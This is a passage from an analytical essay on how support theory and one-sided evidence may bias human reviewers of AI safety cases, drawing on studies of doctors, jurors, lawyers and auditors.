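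The researchers also tested whether people exaggerate the probability of whatever a question asks about. They gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half of them judged the probability that the patient would survive his stay in the hospital, and half the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. If people exaggerated the subject of any question, the total would have been well over 100%. The researchers concluded that people "overestimate what is specified, not what is under evaluation". On this evidence, Haddon-Cave's proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases" would do little to help reviewers unless it also changed what authors put in them.

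Longer lists also changed what people decided to do. Another 148 students read one of two descriptions of a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache. Both said that many diagnoses were possible, but the short version named only sinusitis, while the long one also named four more serious conditions, including an infection inside the skull and bleeding around the brain. Of the students who read the short version, 20% would have ordered a brain scan, compared with 32% of those who read the long one. A reviewer of a safety case often has a similar choice between accepting the evidence and asking for another test, and a document that names few dangers could make the extra test seem unnecessary.

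### How much people discount the unnamed

Koehler and colleagues tried to measure this neglect. Suppose that one of four possibilities, A, B, C or D, must be true, and a person judges A. The alternative is "not A", which covers the other three without naming them. The researchers write its support as

s(not A) = w × (s(B) + s(C) + s(D))

where *w* is between 0 and 1. At *w* = 1 the person gives the unnamed possibilities their full weight. If all four have a support of 1 and *w* is 0.5, the judged probability of each is 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, and the four judgments add up to 160%.

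In their first experiment, 115 students and staff at Stanford learned one course a college student had taken and that the student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. They then judged the probability of each major. Only seven participants gave probabilities that totaled 100% or less. The totals were higher when the course fitted all four majors well, as statistics did, than when it fitted none of them, as physics did. But learning that a student took statistics does not make all four majors more probable at once, since the student has only one.

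The researchers explain this by letting *w* fall as the support for A rises. A person who already has plenty of evidence for A makes less effort to break the remainder into its parts and consider each one. If reviewers behave this way, a large amount of evidence for safety would both increase the support for "safe" and make them less likely to work through the ways the system might be unsafe. Applying an experiment about college majors to safety reviewers is a large extrapolation, though the formula fitted the data in all five of the researchers' experiments, including one about suspects in crime stories.

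There is some direct evidence that people don't consider every possibility. Lagnado and Sloman, in *Inside and outside probability judgment*, describe a study in which people read about real-life situations, such as the events leading up to a firefighter's death, then judged a probability and listed the thoughts behind it. Those who considered a single chain of events gave higher probabilities than those who considered several. The latter tended to drop the less plausible chains before judging. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it would be a bad one for a reviewer, because a catastrophe whose probability has to stay below 0.1% will usually come about through a chain of events that seemed implausible beforehand.

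### The pruned fault tree

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied how people judge fault trees, diagrams much like safety cases. An engineer writes a failure at the top, such as a car that won't start, and divides it into categories of possible causes. Some people saw a full tree and others a pruned one, with several branches missing. Both trees had a branch for all other problems. Anyone who noticed what was missing from the pruned tree should have moved its share of the probability to that branch, but people moved only part of it. *Fault Trees: Sensitivity of Estimated Failure Probabilities to Problem Representation* describes them in its summary as "quite insensitive to what had been left out".

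This is probably the best evidence that a reviewer could overlook the electric shock missing from the insulin pump's hazard log. A safety case may be harder to read critically than a pruned fault tree, since its author need not include a branch for everything else. In the small AI case, the author argues that only two routes to catastrophe are realistic, and the diagram has no box where a reviewer who disagrees can record the doubt. However, looking for omissions is part of a reviewer's job, and the participants had not come to do that.

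In the same study, presenting one branch as two made it seem more important, as support theory would later predict. But adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, made only a small difference. So whether a hazard gets its own branch may matter more than how many pages the author writes about it.

### A worked example

Suppose a reviewer has read only the bare claim that a system is safe, and sees support of 6 for "safe" and 2 for "unsafe". The table shows how the judged risk changes if the author rewrites the document without adding evidence. The support values are invented.

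| What the author unpacks | Support for "safe" | Support for "unsafe" | Judged risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 6 | 2 | 2/8 = 25% |
| Only the safe side | 9 | 2 | 2/11 = 18% |
| Only the unsafe side | 6 | 5 | 5/11 = 45% |
| Both sides | 9 | 5 | 5/14 = 36% |

Unpacking both sides leaves the judged risk above 25%, because the support for "unsafe" has grown two and a half times while the support for "safe" has grown by half. If both had doubled, the judged risk would have stayed at 25%.

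A change of this size could decide whether a reviewer approves a model. Suppose the bare claim leaves the reviewer exactly at the 0.1% threshold, and unpacking multiplies the support on each side by the same factors as in the table. Unpacking only the safe side gives a judged risk of about 0.07%, unpacking only the unsafe side gives 0.25%, and unpacking both gives 0.17%. The reviewer would approve the model in the first case and reject it in the other two. However, the doctors in the experiments judged much larger probabilities, and the same factors may not apply to a risk of 0.1%.

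The table also assumes that rewriting one side leaves the support for the other unchanged. *Comparability Effects in Probability Judgments* found that this assumption fails systematically when people judge a cyclist's chances in a simulated race. It could easily fail in a safety case too. A reviewer who reads about the ways a red team can miss an attack may also trust the red team's report less. The support for "safe" would then drop below 6, and the judged risk would rise above 45%.

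### Which side a safety argument unpacks

Some safety arguments give several independent reasons why a system is safe. A developer might say that a model is unable to copy itself out of the company's servers, or that the servers would contain it if it tried. Google DeepMind's case about scheming includes an either-or argument of this sort. The argument lists specific ways the system could be safe but covers all the ways it could be unsafe with the single vague word "unsafe". Support theory suggests that this difference in detail will lower a reviewer's estimate of the risk, even if the reviewer already knew about both defenses.

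Some of the extra confidence that reviewers gain when a safety case lists two defenses separately may be justified. If each defense has a one in ten chance of failing, and the failures are independent, both will fail only one time in a hundred. A reviewer who learns about the second defense from the safety case should therefore think the system safer. Any confidence that comes only from seeing the two defenses listed separately would be bias.

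Support theory's rule is also hard to apply to safety cases because it is about parts that exclude one another, as a homicide by a stranger excludes one by an acquaintance. A model can be both unable to escape and well contained. To fit the theory, the author would have to write "the model is unable to escape, or it is able to but the servers contain it", and hardly anyone writes like that. A reviewer who adds up the support for two overlapping reasons could count some of the same evidence twice.

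A hazard-by-hazard argument works differently because it names ways for the system to be unsafe. The insulin pump's safety case lists infection and two other hazards, and this list may raise the judged risk compared with a bare statement that the pump is safe. If so, a one-sided document does not always reassure its readers. But the list omits electric shock, and if the pruned fault tree is any guide, the reviewer will largely neglect that hazard. The reviewer could end up worrying too much about infection and too little about electric shock, and would probably divide the available time and questions accordingly.

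The prediction is uncertain even for the listed hazards. Each branch of the tree names a hazard and then gives evidence that the engineers have dealt with it. Naming the hazard may make it more prominent, but the evidence should make it seem less plausible. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on the quality of the evidence, and the theory does not cover that.

The row of assumptions in the small AI safety case should have a similar effect to a list of hazards, since each assumption points to a way the argument could be wrong. According to the theory, a reviewer who reads the row should estimate a higher chance of a serious flaw than one who reads only the argument. An author could perhaps weaken the effect by writing "nobody steals the model", which mentions theft only to rule it out.

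Support theory predicts overconfidence in reviewers most clearly when a safety case gives several reasons for safety and no list of dangers. When a safety case works through a list of hazards, the theory predicts something more like misplaced attention, so it does not predict that safety cases in general make reviewers overconfident.

### When a list makes a danger seem less likely

Longer lists do not always raise the judged probability. In one experiment in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001), 162 first-year students answered questions such as how likely it was that Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, hates some types of pets. Across all the questions, the average answer was 56% without any examples, 57% with a typical example (such as "tarantulas or some other types of pets")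 and 45% with an unlikely one (such as "horses or some other types of pets").

Mentioning horses cannot make it less likely that Sarah hates some pet, since the question still covers every pet. The researchers think that people understand a general phrase through its typical examples, and that listed examples replace those typical ones. A student who would have thought of tarantulas thinks of horses instead. When students only memorized a list containing the word "horses" beforehand, their answers stayed at 55%, so the example evidently affected answers only when it was part of what students were judging.

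Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, also found that listing typical examples made no difference and listing atypical ones lowered the judged probability. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" was less likely than death from "a disease". Rottenstreich had helped to develop support theory. He and Tversky had earlier predicted three times that unpacking a hypothesis would raise its judged probability, and found the effect twice.

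The doctors' results fit with these if the effect depends on how strong the examples are. Appendicitis was a strong candidate for the woman with abdominal pain, and naming it added much support for "something else". Sloman and colleagues also found that atypical examples could raise the judged probability if they had more support than the examples they replaced. Cirrhosis is a weaker example of a fatal disease than cancer or heart disease, which people would probably have thought of unprompted.

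This is worrying for safety cases because their authors choose the examples. A developer naturally writes most about the hazards it has studied and knows how to control. If those hazards are minor or far-fetched, a reviewer who reads about them may judge danger of any kind to be less likely than if the document had listed no hazards. This can happen without the developer intending it.

People seem to judge an event more likely when its description lists varied examples. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai compared lists of similar examples with lists of varied ones in four experiments, with 1,115 participants in all. People thought an Italian businessman more likely to visit "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" than "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". One possible reason is that varied examples bring more of the category to mind. If so,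 a reviewer who reads about five kinds of cyberattack may keep thinking about cyberattacks, while one who reads about a cyberattack, a theft and a monitoring failure might think of a fourth kind of problem.

Unpacking an event, or describing it in more detail, can also make it seem less likely. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) often found this effect across six studies, especially when people could easily have thought of the details themselves. A longer description is harder to take in, and people seem to treat the difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. A reviewer who already knows the standard hazards might therefore judge them less likely after reading a tedious list of them. An elaborate argument for safety could likewise make safety seem less likely, in which case a shorter argument would serve the developer better.

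People may also pay too much attention to the most likely alternative. Lagnado and Sloman describe a raffle in which a person holds 17 of the 59 tickets and five other people hold the rest. People felt more optimistic about winning when the others held 9, 9, 8, 8 and 8 tickets than when they held 16, 7, 7, 6 and 6, although the chance of winning is the same. A reviewer who thinks like this would worry more about one likely route to catastrophe than about several unlikely ones with the same total probability.

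### Problems with the formula

The probabilities people assign to two complementary hypotheses do not always sum to one. Lagnado and Sloman report that Yamagishi (2002) described to people a woman called Rhonda, who was deeply concerned about discrimination but was also pro-life and very active in her church. People judged how likely she was to belong to various groups, such as feminist bank tellers, and how likely she was not to belong to them. Some pairs of answers summed to more than one. Rhonda resembled a feminist in some ways but not in others, and people seemed to focus on the resemblances when judging whether she was one and on the differences when judging whether she wasn't. A safety case with strong evidence on both sides might produce the same inconsistency. For such a case, asking "how likely is it to be unsafe?" could help after all.

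When people's probabilities for two complementary hypotheses sum to one, the form of the question may be partly responsible. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty* argues that answering on a scale from 0 to 100 draws attention to the alternative, because the person has to divide 100 points between the two hypotheses. Someone who only forms a feeling of certainty has no such prompt. If that is right, a reviewer who must write down a probability may weigh the evidence for danger more fairly than one who only has to report "high confidence" that a model is safe.

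*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) instead attributes the overlarge totals to random errors in what people recall. An estimate close to zero has more room to be wrong upward than downward, so errors tend to raise low estimates and, for the same reason, lower high ones. Suppose that errors move every estimate a fifth of the way toward 50%. Four possibilities that each have a true probability of 25% will then get 30% each, for a total of 120%. A pair of 80% and 20% becomes 74% and 26%, which still adds up to 100%. Support theory predicts the same pattern, but here it arises without anyone neglecting unnamed possibilities.

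Random error may well account for part of the doctors' total of 164%. It does not obviously explain why more students ordered a brain scan after reading a longer list of diagnoses, because nobody in that experiment was adding up separate estimates. The pruned fault tree result is also hard to explain as random error, because people with complete and incomplete trees both made errors, but only those with incomplete trees failed to allow for the missing branches.

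### Expert judgment and accuracy

Expertise does not seem to protect reliably against this effect. Besides the doctors, Koehler and colleagues cite a study of options traders, whose probabilities for a complete set of outcomes also added up to more than 100%. Reviewers of AI systems work in different conditions from the doctors, who read one short paragraph each. A reviewer may have weeks, can talk to colleagues and can ask the developer for more information, which should make it easier to notice a missing hazard. But the physicians in Tel Aviv had advantages that an AI reviewer lacks, such as experience with many similar patients and published survival rates, and they still gave too much weight to the outcome in the question. None of these experts had read a long argument for one conclusion, as people do in experiments with one-sided legal arguments.

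Support theory describes how people judge probabilities but does not determine which judgment is correct. In the heart attack experiment, naming an outcome made people's estimates less accurate, since every group's average was higher than the frequency in the medical literature. But a reminder about hung juries probably improved estimates. A list helps a reviewer if it supplies a possibility they had forgotten, but it may not if it only makes a familiar danger more vivid.

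Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break up broad categories and compare possibilities at a similar level of detail, instead of comparing one specific diagnosis with an unspecified remainder. They think unpacking the alternative could reduce overconfidence, but their experiments measured only how judgments changed, not whether the advice made doctors more accurate. For a safety case, following this advice would mean describing the ways a system could be unsafe in as much detail as the reasons to think it safe. In the worked example, a reviewer with both descriptions put the risk at 36%. But that figure depends on how long the lists are. If a critic kept adding plausible dangers until the support for "unsafe" reached 14, the same reviewer would put the risk at 14/23, or 61%, without any new evidence.

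## What people conclude when they hear only one side

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) studied a situation closer to a safety reviewer's than that of the support theory experiments, where nobody was trying to persuade the participants. They found that people who heard only one party to a legal dispute leaned toward that party, although they knew they had not heard the other. These people were also slightly more confident than people who had heard both.

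### The 1996 experiments

The researchers wrote up six disputes based on real cases: two civil, two criminal and two over child custody. Each had a paragraph of background and a short argument for each side. In one, a union representative named David Thornton was talking to employees on the floor of a drugstore when a manager told him he would be arrested unless he left or met them in a back room during their breaks. Thornton refused, the police handcuffed him, and he later sued the store for false arrest. His side argued that he had talked to employees on the floor for years and that the store only wanted to intimidate him. The store argued that the union contract allowed the manager's demand. The background paragraph mentioned both the contract and the custom of talking to employees on the floor, so someone who read only Thornton's argument could have guessed most of the store's.

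The participants were 137 students at San Jose State University. Some read both sides of every case and voted for a winner. The rest read the background, either alone or with one side's argument, and estimated how many of 20 fully informed jurors had voted for the plaintiff. ("Plaintiff" here includes the prosecution in criminal cases and the mother in custody cases.) They also gave a low and a high estimate, and were supposed to be 90% sure that the real number lay between them. A narrower range meant more confidence. The jurors made the same predictions about one another.

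| | Background only | Plaintiff's side only | Defendant's side only | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted votes for the plaintiff, out of 20 | 10.3 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Width of the 90% range, in votes | 10.8 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 11.1 |
| Average error, in percentage points | 21 | 22 | 18 | 18 |

People who read only the plaintiff's side predicted almost three more votes for the plaintiff than people who read only the defendant's. The average range was 10.4 votes wide across the two one-sided groups and 11.1 for people who read both sides.

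These results show reader bias in a fairly pure form, and a misunderstanding is unlikely to explain them. The instructions told participants that the jurors had read both sides, and a reminder came with each case. Participants also knew that they had been assigned an argument at random, so receiving the plaintiff's argument didn't suggest that the plaintiff had the better case. The arguments added no facts to the background and contained no surprises. Someone who allowed fully for the missing side would have made roughly the same prediction whichever argument they read. They would also have given a wider range than the jurors did, because they had to guess at an argument as well as at the votes.

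A third experiment replaced the written arguments with video. Two actors played the lawyers in the two civil cases, speaking for nearly four minutes each, and 203 students watched one side or both. On average, students predicted 12.6 votes for the plaintiff after hearing only the plaintiff's lawyer, 7.7 after only the defendant's and 9.9 after both. The one-sided groups were 4.9 votes apart, compared with about 3.6 for the same two cases in writing, so the longer, spoken arguments evidently did not make people more careful. Students who heard one side again gave narrower ranges, of 7.9 votes compared with 8.6 for those who heard both.

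The findings on confidence and accuracy are weaker than the finding on bias. People who read one side were only a little more confident, since a difference of 0.7 votes is small when the ranges cover about half the scale. One-sided reading also did not always reduce accuracy. People who read only the plaintiff's side made larger errors than those who read both, but people who read only the defendant's side did just as well as those who read both, probably by luck. The real votes slightly favored the defendants, and people who read both sides had expected the plaintiffs to do better, so a bias toward the defendant happened to correct a common mistake. In the video experiment, the one-sided groups were off by 24 points and the two-sided group by 22, a difference that could easily be chance.

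The participants were also students predicting other students' votes, whereas a safety reviewer has to judge whether a model is dangerous, which doesn't depend on how colleagues would vote.

Two smaller results seem relevant to safety reviews. First, the bias was largest when the sides were evenly matched and both arguments were persuasive, and smallest when the jurors nearly all agreed. This pattern rests on only six cases, but it makes sense. If it holds for safety cases, a one-sided document will do little harm when the system is obviously safe or dangerous, and will mislead reviewers most in close cases, where their judgment matters most. Second, as people judged more cases, those given partial information became more confident, while those given both sides became less so.

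In the last experiment, 149 Stanford students each read one side of the two civil cases. Before predicting the vote, half of them were asked whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The predictions of plaintiff-only and defendant-only readers were 7.1 votes apart without this question and 2.7 votes apart with it. On average, the students who got the question rated the unseen side as only slightly weaker than the one they had read. They had a sensible opinion of the missing arguments, but students who weren't asked for it seem not to have used it.

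That is an impressive effect for a question short enough to fit on one line of a review form. But Brenner and colleagues reported only that the gap shrank, not whether the predictions came closer to the real votes. The remaining gap of 2.7 votes was also about as large as the gap in the first experiment, which did not include the question. Bias varied considerably across groups of students and sets of cases, so reviewers should not expect the question to remove a fixed share of it.

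### A larger experiment with a hidden gap

*The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) reports a similar experiment with 1,261 Americans. Participants read about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommended either merging it with another school or keeping it separate. One group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. The others read the neutral point and the arguments for one side only.

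Among people who read both sides, 55% recommended merging, compared with about 88% of those who read only the arguments for it and about 23% of those who read only the arguments against. People who read one side rated their confidence at 71 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those who read both. They also considered their information just as adequate, and themselves just as competent to decide, as people who read both sides did.

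This experiment and the one from 1996 had similar results on confidence, but this one measured people's own decisions instead of their guesses about a jury. It is a weaker test of reader bias, however, because nobody told the participants that anything was missing, whereas a safety reviewer normally knows that the developer wrote the document.

Half of the one-sided readers then read the arguments they had missed. Their confidence fell from 71 to 67, and enough of them changed their minds that they favored merging at about the same rate as people who had read everything from the start. Gehlbach and colleagues had expected people to cling to their first answer, and suspect that participants changed their minds easily because they had no earlier opinions about an imaginary school. A reviewer who has spent months with a developer may find that harder, but the result is encouraging for anyone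 who wants to show reviewers a counter-case, even late in the process.

### How agreement raises confidence

Brenner and colleagues think people who hear one side feel surer than people who hear both because confidence depends mainly on how well the available information fits together. One party's argument is consistent, but adding the other party's introduces contradictions. People who read only the background had the least information, yet their average range was wider than that of people who had also read one side, so having less to read doesn't explain the result.

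They cite two pieces of earlier research that fit this explanation. In a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp, people became more confident as they received more information about a case, though their accuracy hardly changed. The new information mostly agreed with what they already had. Peterson and Pitz asked people to predict how many games a baseball team would win, and found that people generally gave wider ranges when the facts conflicted, such as good pitching and poor hitting.

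Agreement is sometimes a good reason for confidence. If three people measure a room separately and get the same length, they are probably right. But a new piece of evidence should raise confidence in a claim only to the extent that it would probably have come out differently if the claim were false. In a one-sided document, several pieces of evidence may share a weakness, so they could agree even if the claim were false.

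Suppose the reviewer of the small AI safety case reads that the model failed every task the red team wrote, that it failed them again after extra training, and that two outside experts who studied the results agree it could not help anyone attack a power grid. Each finding supports the one before. The later findings do rule out some mistakes, such as missing an ability that the model had but did not show the first time. If the red team overlooked a practical method of attack, though, all three findings would look the same. Reading them should not change the reviewer's estimate of that danger, but it may well make the reviewer feel more certain of the whole conclusion.

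### Reasons against one's own answer

People also reason one-sidedly without hearing anyone else's case. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, gave volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers chose an answer and gave the probability that it was correct. Answering normally, they were right 63% of the time but gave an average probability of 72%, so they were overconfident by about nine percentage points. On further questions, they first listed every reason they could think of for and against each answer. They were then right 67% of the time with an average probability of 70%, and their overconfidence fell to about three points.

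The second experiment tested which kind of reason had helped. After choosing an answer, 66 people wrote down one reason in its favor, 66 wrote one reason against it, and 68 wrote one of each. The researchers measured calibration as the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the share of answers that were right, so a score of zero is perfect. Writing a reason in favor made almost no difference, presumably because people think of such reasons anyway. Writing a reason against the chosen answer improved the score from 0.015 to 0.009.

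Writing one reason of each kind did not reliably help, which surprised the researchers. They noticed that the opposing reasons in this group often only qualified the supporting ones. A token objection might help the writer of a safety case just as little. The evidence is not clear-cut, however, because this group's score improved by the same amount, from 0.012 to 0.006, although that change could have been chance. Another 44 people wrote a reason for each answer before choosing between them, and did not improve.

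People found it hard to argue against themselves. Eleven of the 66 people asked to write opposing reasons wrote only or mostly supporting ones, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. In the first experiment, even people who listed reasons on both sides based their confidence on how strong the supporting reasons were. Their confidence was practically unrelated to the strength of the opposing reasons. Koriat and colleagues concluded that extra effort helps little unless people use it to look for reasons they might be wrong.

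The questions had correct answers, so this study is better evidence about accuracy than the jury experiments. But the participants judged answers they had chosen themselves, whereas a reviewer judges someone else's answer and may find it easier to criticize.

### When a weak opponent strengthens the case

Supplying the missing side can make the problem worse if the opposing argument is weak. *When negative evidence increases confidence* (McKenzie, Lee and Chen, 2002) describes four experiments in which people heard both sides of a dispute. A case that people considered weak support for one side when they judged it alone often made them more confident in the other side. This happened more often when the case they heard first was strong.

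McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to people's assumption that each side has selected its best evidence. A case therefore has to be fairly strong to persuade them at all, and a weaker one counts against the side presenting it. When it was clear that a weak case was unbiased, it moved people toward the side its evidence supported.

*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) uses a game to show that this reaction can be reasonable. A contestant sees five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, and may show one of them to a judge who can't see the rest. The contestant wins if the judge decides that the five sticks average more than five inches. A six-inch stick is above that mark, but a contestant who had a nine-inch stick would have shown it instead, so the other four are probably short.

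Of the 723 participants, 67% expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these people acted as judges and saw weak evidence, their average belief in the contestant's side fell to about 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The other third expected contestants to hold back, and their average stayed at 50 after they saw weak evidence. The researchers measured these expectations but did not change them, so another difference between the two groups could explain part of the result.

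Most people in this game corrected for a one-sided source without help, which the students in the jury experiments largely failed to do. One likely reason is that the players knew what the strongest possible evidence would be. A judge could tell that a six-inch stick was weak evidence because sticks go up to nine inches. A reviewer of an AI safety case often has no such scale, and so cannot tell whether a report of forty failed tasks is weak evidence or the strongest anyone could produce.

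The same reasoning makes a weak critic dangerous. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a safety case has a serious flaw, and a critic who has examined it comes back with only minor complaints. If the critic would have found a serious flaw nine times out of ten, the chance that one remains is

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 1.1%

The first 0.1 is the chance of a serious flaw, and the second is the chance that the critic missed it. If there is no serious flaw, the critic is certain to return with minor complaints. The reviewer should now approve the model, because the chance of a serious flaw has fallen below the 2% limit from the earlier arithmetic. But a critic with one weekend and no access to the model might find a serious flaw only one time in ten. The chance that one remains would then be about 9.1%, only slightly below the original 10%. A reviewer who assumed that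 this critic was as likely to find a flaw as the first would approve the model after an examination that showed very little. These numbers are invented, but any reviewer relying on a critic's report needs to know how hard the critic looked and with what resources.

### Lawyers

Lawyers know better than most people that there is another side, and they eventually learn how their cases end. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked American lawyers with a case heading for trial to name the least they would count as a win and the probability of achieving it, then followed 481 cases to the end. On average, the lawyers gave themselves a 64% chance of meeting their goals, but they met them 57% of the time. Those who were at least 86% confident succeeded only 70% of the time, according to UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study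 finds*.

At the other end of the scale, lawyers who gave themselves a chance of 45% or less predicted 27% on average and won 48% of the time. Random error would produce some of this pattern, since the highest estimates in any group tend to be too high and the lowest too low. It would not easily explain why the overall average estimate was also too high.

Lawyers with more than ten years of practice were as overconfident as those with less. The lawyers may have had trouble learning from their results because they tended to remember them as better than they were. About 66% believed afterward that they had met their goal, though only 57% had. But Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues mention an earlier Dutch study of criminal lawyers in which specialists were better calibrated than general practitioners, so experience with one kind of case may help more than years in the profession.

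The researchers also tried the remedy that had worked when students answered general-knowledge questions. They asked 212 of the lawyers why they might fail before asking for a probability. This didn't change the estimates of the lawyers, who had a stake in the result. Their average was 64.3%, the same as the other lawyers'. Eighteen of the 212 declined to give a single reason. Many of the rest blamed the judge, the jury, the witnesses or the client, which they may already have allowed for.

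These lawyers were advocates, so they resemble the people who write safety cases more than the people who review them. Lawyers also choose many of their clients and may prefer strong cases. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) avoided this selection problem by assigning roles at random. In a classroom exercise, 391 law students worked on a real insider-trading case in groups of three. One student argued for the government, one argued for the defendant and one acted as a Supreme Court justice. Most had received their roles less than 40 minutes before they predicted the winner. Of the students who had argued for the government, 50% expected it to win, compared with 20% of those who had argued for the defendant and 40% of the justices.

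All of these students had just heard an opponent argue the other side, but that did not cancel the effect of having taken a side themselves. In some classes, half the students also read a reminder to answer now as a "neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points with the reminder and 31 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

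This suggests that what safety reviewers did before the review matters a good deal. An employee who helped a developer plan its tests in the spring and joins the review committee in the fall is more like the student advocates than the justices, and reminding the employee to be impartial probably won't change that.

### Financial auditors

Auditors are a closer match to safety reviewers, because they judge what a company says about itself and have a professional duty to be skeptical. When they find an error in the accounts, they typically ask the company's managers what caused it. A manager who made the error on purpose may try to pass it off as accidental or appropriate, as Hamilton, Smith and Carlisle describe in *Explaining Away Intentional Misstatements*. The auditor then has to judge an explanation from the party with the most to gain from it, much as a safety reviewer does.

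In many audits, one person does the work and a more senior colleague reviews it. Bloomberg BNA's *Study Suggests Audit Reviews Can Absorb Biases of Auditors* (2015) describes an experiment with 119 managers and senior managers at two of the four largest accounting firms, who averaged nine years of experience. All received the same background information about a client. Some then learned that the auditor who prepared the work had found the client's controller extremely pleasant, and others that the auditor had found the controller arrogant and condescending. The preparer's feelings could lead these experienced reviewers to widely different recommendations. A controller's rudeness may be a faint sign of trouble, but it hardly justifies a large difference.

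The format of the work matters too, and a format that covers both sides of the evidence can still mislead. In *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos on the Judgments of Audit Reviewees and Reviewers*, Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003) had auditors assess how well a company's controls would prevent fraud, using a real client where fraud had occurred. Some wrote a memo supporting their conclusion, and some wrote a balanced one. Others went through the controls component by component, giving the important positive and negative evidence for each. The auditors who worked by component thought the controls were more likely to prevent fraud than either other group did.

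Even a company with fraud may have more good features than bad ones, so an auditor who works through every component, which sounds like the most careful method, ends up with a long list of good features. The type of memo an auditor wrote could also affect reviewers' judgments. A safety case organized by hazard has a similar structure. If forty branches contain good evidence and one contains a serious doubt, listing everything fairly may make the doubt easy to miss. However, Agoglia and colleagues studied company controls rather than safety cases, and a reviewer who knows that one failed branch can defeat the whole argument may read the list differently.

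### Would a professional safety reviewer do better?

Reviewers may well be less biased than the students in the jury experiments. They have more time and access to the developer, and they may face consequences for a mistake, which the students did not. An expert in network security can think of attacks that a student would miss, and the results for the Dutch lawyers suggest that specialized knowledge may improve calibration. A duty to be skeptical could also keep reviewers asking how strong the other side's case is, a question that helped the Stanford students.

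But those students did not lack knowledge. They could easily have guessed the missing arguments, and they judged them sensibly when asked about them. They mainly failed to think about the other side unprompted. A security expert could likewise fail to use what they know. Expertise may also make people too confident in their own judgment. *Optimistic Overconfidence* cites a finding that nearly 90% of magistrate judges believed higher courts reversed them less often than most of their peers, which can't be true of that many judges. People this confident may see little need to fill in a form about what they have overlooked.

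The effect of a duty to be skeptical depends largely on what it requires someone to do. Reminding the law students to be neutral had no detectable effect, and Koriat and colleagues mention that in research on hindsight, neither warnings nor appeals to work harder helped. Specific tasks have done better, such as rating the unseen side or writing down a reason against one's answer, though writing down a reason failed with practicing lawyers. A rule that tells a safety reviewer to "exercise professional skepticism" is closer to the law students' reminder. It would be more like a specific task if it required the reviewer to write down the most likely way for the argument to be wrong and what evidence would reveal it.

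Accountability probably makes reviewers try harder, but the extra effort may go into confirming what the developer wrote. Its effect also depends on whom the reviewer has to satisfy. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that lawyers may be overconfident partly because they need to appear confident in front of clients. In an experiment in *Auditor Skepticism and Client Ill Will*, clients resented highly skeptical auditors, then gave them less evidence and became more likely to recommend hiring a different auditor. An outside evaluator who depends on an AI developer for access and future work could face the same reaction, and would then have even more one-sided documents to review. The EU's AI Office is better placed because it can demand documents and does not need the developer's business.

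Professional reviewers probably do somewhat better than students, but it would be unwise to rely on that. None of these experiments gave a professional reviewer a one-sided safety argument, and the studies of lawyers and auditors mostly measured other pressures, such as loyalty to a client or the influence of a colleague. Experts' main advantage would be knowing what good evidence looks like, as the judges in the stick game did. A structural engineer who has seen two hundred bridge reports would notice if one had no fatigue test. But few people have read even twenty safety cases for advanced AI systems, and the systems change so quickly that evidence thorough enough for last year's model may be inadequate for this year's.

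## What adversarial court procedure corrects, and what it distorts

Courts usually deal with one-sided argument by letting a second advocate argue the other side. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have studied how well this works, mostly by comparing it with the continental European practice of having the judge investigate. An opponent seems to help a judge resist a first impression. But two advocates also skew the evidence, and an advocate who lacks the facts can do little.

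### Who investigates and who argues

In an adversarial trial, as in England or the United States, each party finds its own evidence, calls its own witnesses and questions the other side's. The judge or jury mostly listens. In an inquisitorial trial, the judge does most of the questioning. In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, Damaska describes how a witness there tells the story in their own words, answers the judge's questions, and then takes a few from the lawyers. The lawyers still argue against each other at the end.

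In an *ex parte* hearing, only one side appears. The usual example is a police officer's request for a search warrant, which the suspect mustn't know about. American legal ethics rules partly make up for the missing opponent by requiring a lawyer who appears alone to tell the judge every material fact, including the unfavorable ones.

In an ordinary safety case review, the developer submits a document and answers questions about it, and nobody speaks for the people the model might harm. A reviewer who can demand documents and run tests, as the EU's AI Office can, has some of the powers of an inquisitorial judge. But Damaska points out that such a judge has to read a file about the case beforehand to ask sensible questions, and so forms a theory early and may be more receptive to whatever fits it. In a safety review, the developer writes that file, whereas in a European criminal court a state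 agency normally gathers the evidence for it.

### Resisting a first impression

In 1972 John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested whether opposing advocates help a judge who already has a theory. College students decided whether a man who had used force after someone attacked him in a tavern had acted in lawful self-defense. They heard 50 short statements of fact, 25 suggesting that the force was justified and 25 suggesting that it was not. Half the students had first heard a series of similar cases, most of them unlawful, which led them to expect guilt. Some students heard one person read all 50 statements, while others heard a "prosecutor" and a "defense" lawyer at separate tables read 25 each.

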